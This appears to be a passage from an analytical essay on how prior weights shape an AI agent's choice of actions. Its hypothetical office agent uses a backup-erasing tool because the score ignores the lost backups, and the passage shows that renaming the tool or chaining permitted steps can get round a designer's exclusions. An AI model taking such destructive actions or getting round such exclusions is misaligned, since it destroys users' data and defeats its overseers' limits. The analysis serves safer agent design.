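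If people took an action in none of 10,000 independent choices, their true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Using this cautious estimate as the prior weight gives the action an 87% chance of being chosen when λ is 0.5 and its payoff is 5 higher than the alternatives, whereas a prior of zero blocks it completely.

If the prior gives an action zero probability, the agent also never takes it and so learns nothing about it. For products, Caplin and colleagues suggest temporarily taxing popular options and subsidizing unpopular ones, so that early buyers try more of them. This is reasonable for films or restaurants, where a bad choice wastes one evening. A tool that might destroy data needs a safer trial, such as a test on copies of the files.

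Nor does a zero help much if the agent can get the same result by combining permitted steps.

### One new tool, four priors

Suppose an office agent has to free disk space. It can archive old files or ask the user, and each has a payoff of 1. Someone then adds a tool that erases the backups. The tool has a payoff of 2 because it frees more space and the score doesn't count the loss of the backups. The table gives the probability that the agent uses the tool when λ is 0.5, for a payoff of 2 and for a payoff of 6. The imitator's 0.1%, the designer's 0.01% and the relearned default's starting value of 1% are assumptions.

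| Source of the prior | Prior weight on the new tool | Use at payoff 2 | Use at payoff 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per consequence | 33% | 79% | 99.99% |
| Agent's record from before the tool | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Default relearned from 1%, fourth round | 1% at first | 97% | 100% |
| Imitator of people who lacked the tool | 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| Designer's weight on destructive tools | 0.01% | 0.07% | 69% |

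A rationally inattentive agent that knew the new tool always scored higher would use it every time. The frozen record keeps the tool out only because the record is older than the tool. At the higher payoff, none of the positive weights does much to prevent the tool's use.

Suppose the tool appears under ten names. The designer's figures stay the same if someone puts all ten names in the destructive group. Giving equal weight to each consequence also produces the same answer if the test for sameness identifies the ten names as one tool. If the test fails, the probability of using the tool at payoff 2 rises from 79% to 97%. An imitator that gave each unfamiliar name a prior probability of 0.1% would raise the probability of use from 0.7% to 6.9%. The frozen record gives all ten names a prior probability of zero.

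The table would look the same if the new tool were harmless and its high score were accurate. With the imitator's prior, the agent would leave a useful tool unused more than 99% of the time at payoff 2, and with the frozen record it would never use the tool. A designer could give the tool zero weight at first, test it on copies of the files, and set its weight according to the results. If the tool proved harmless, a weight of 30% would lead the agent to use it 76% of the time.
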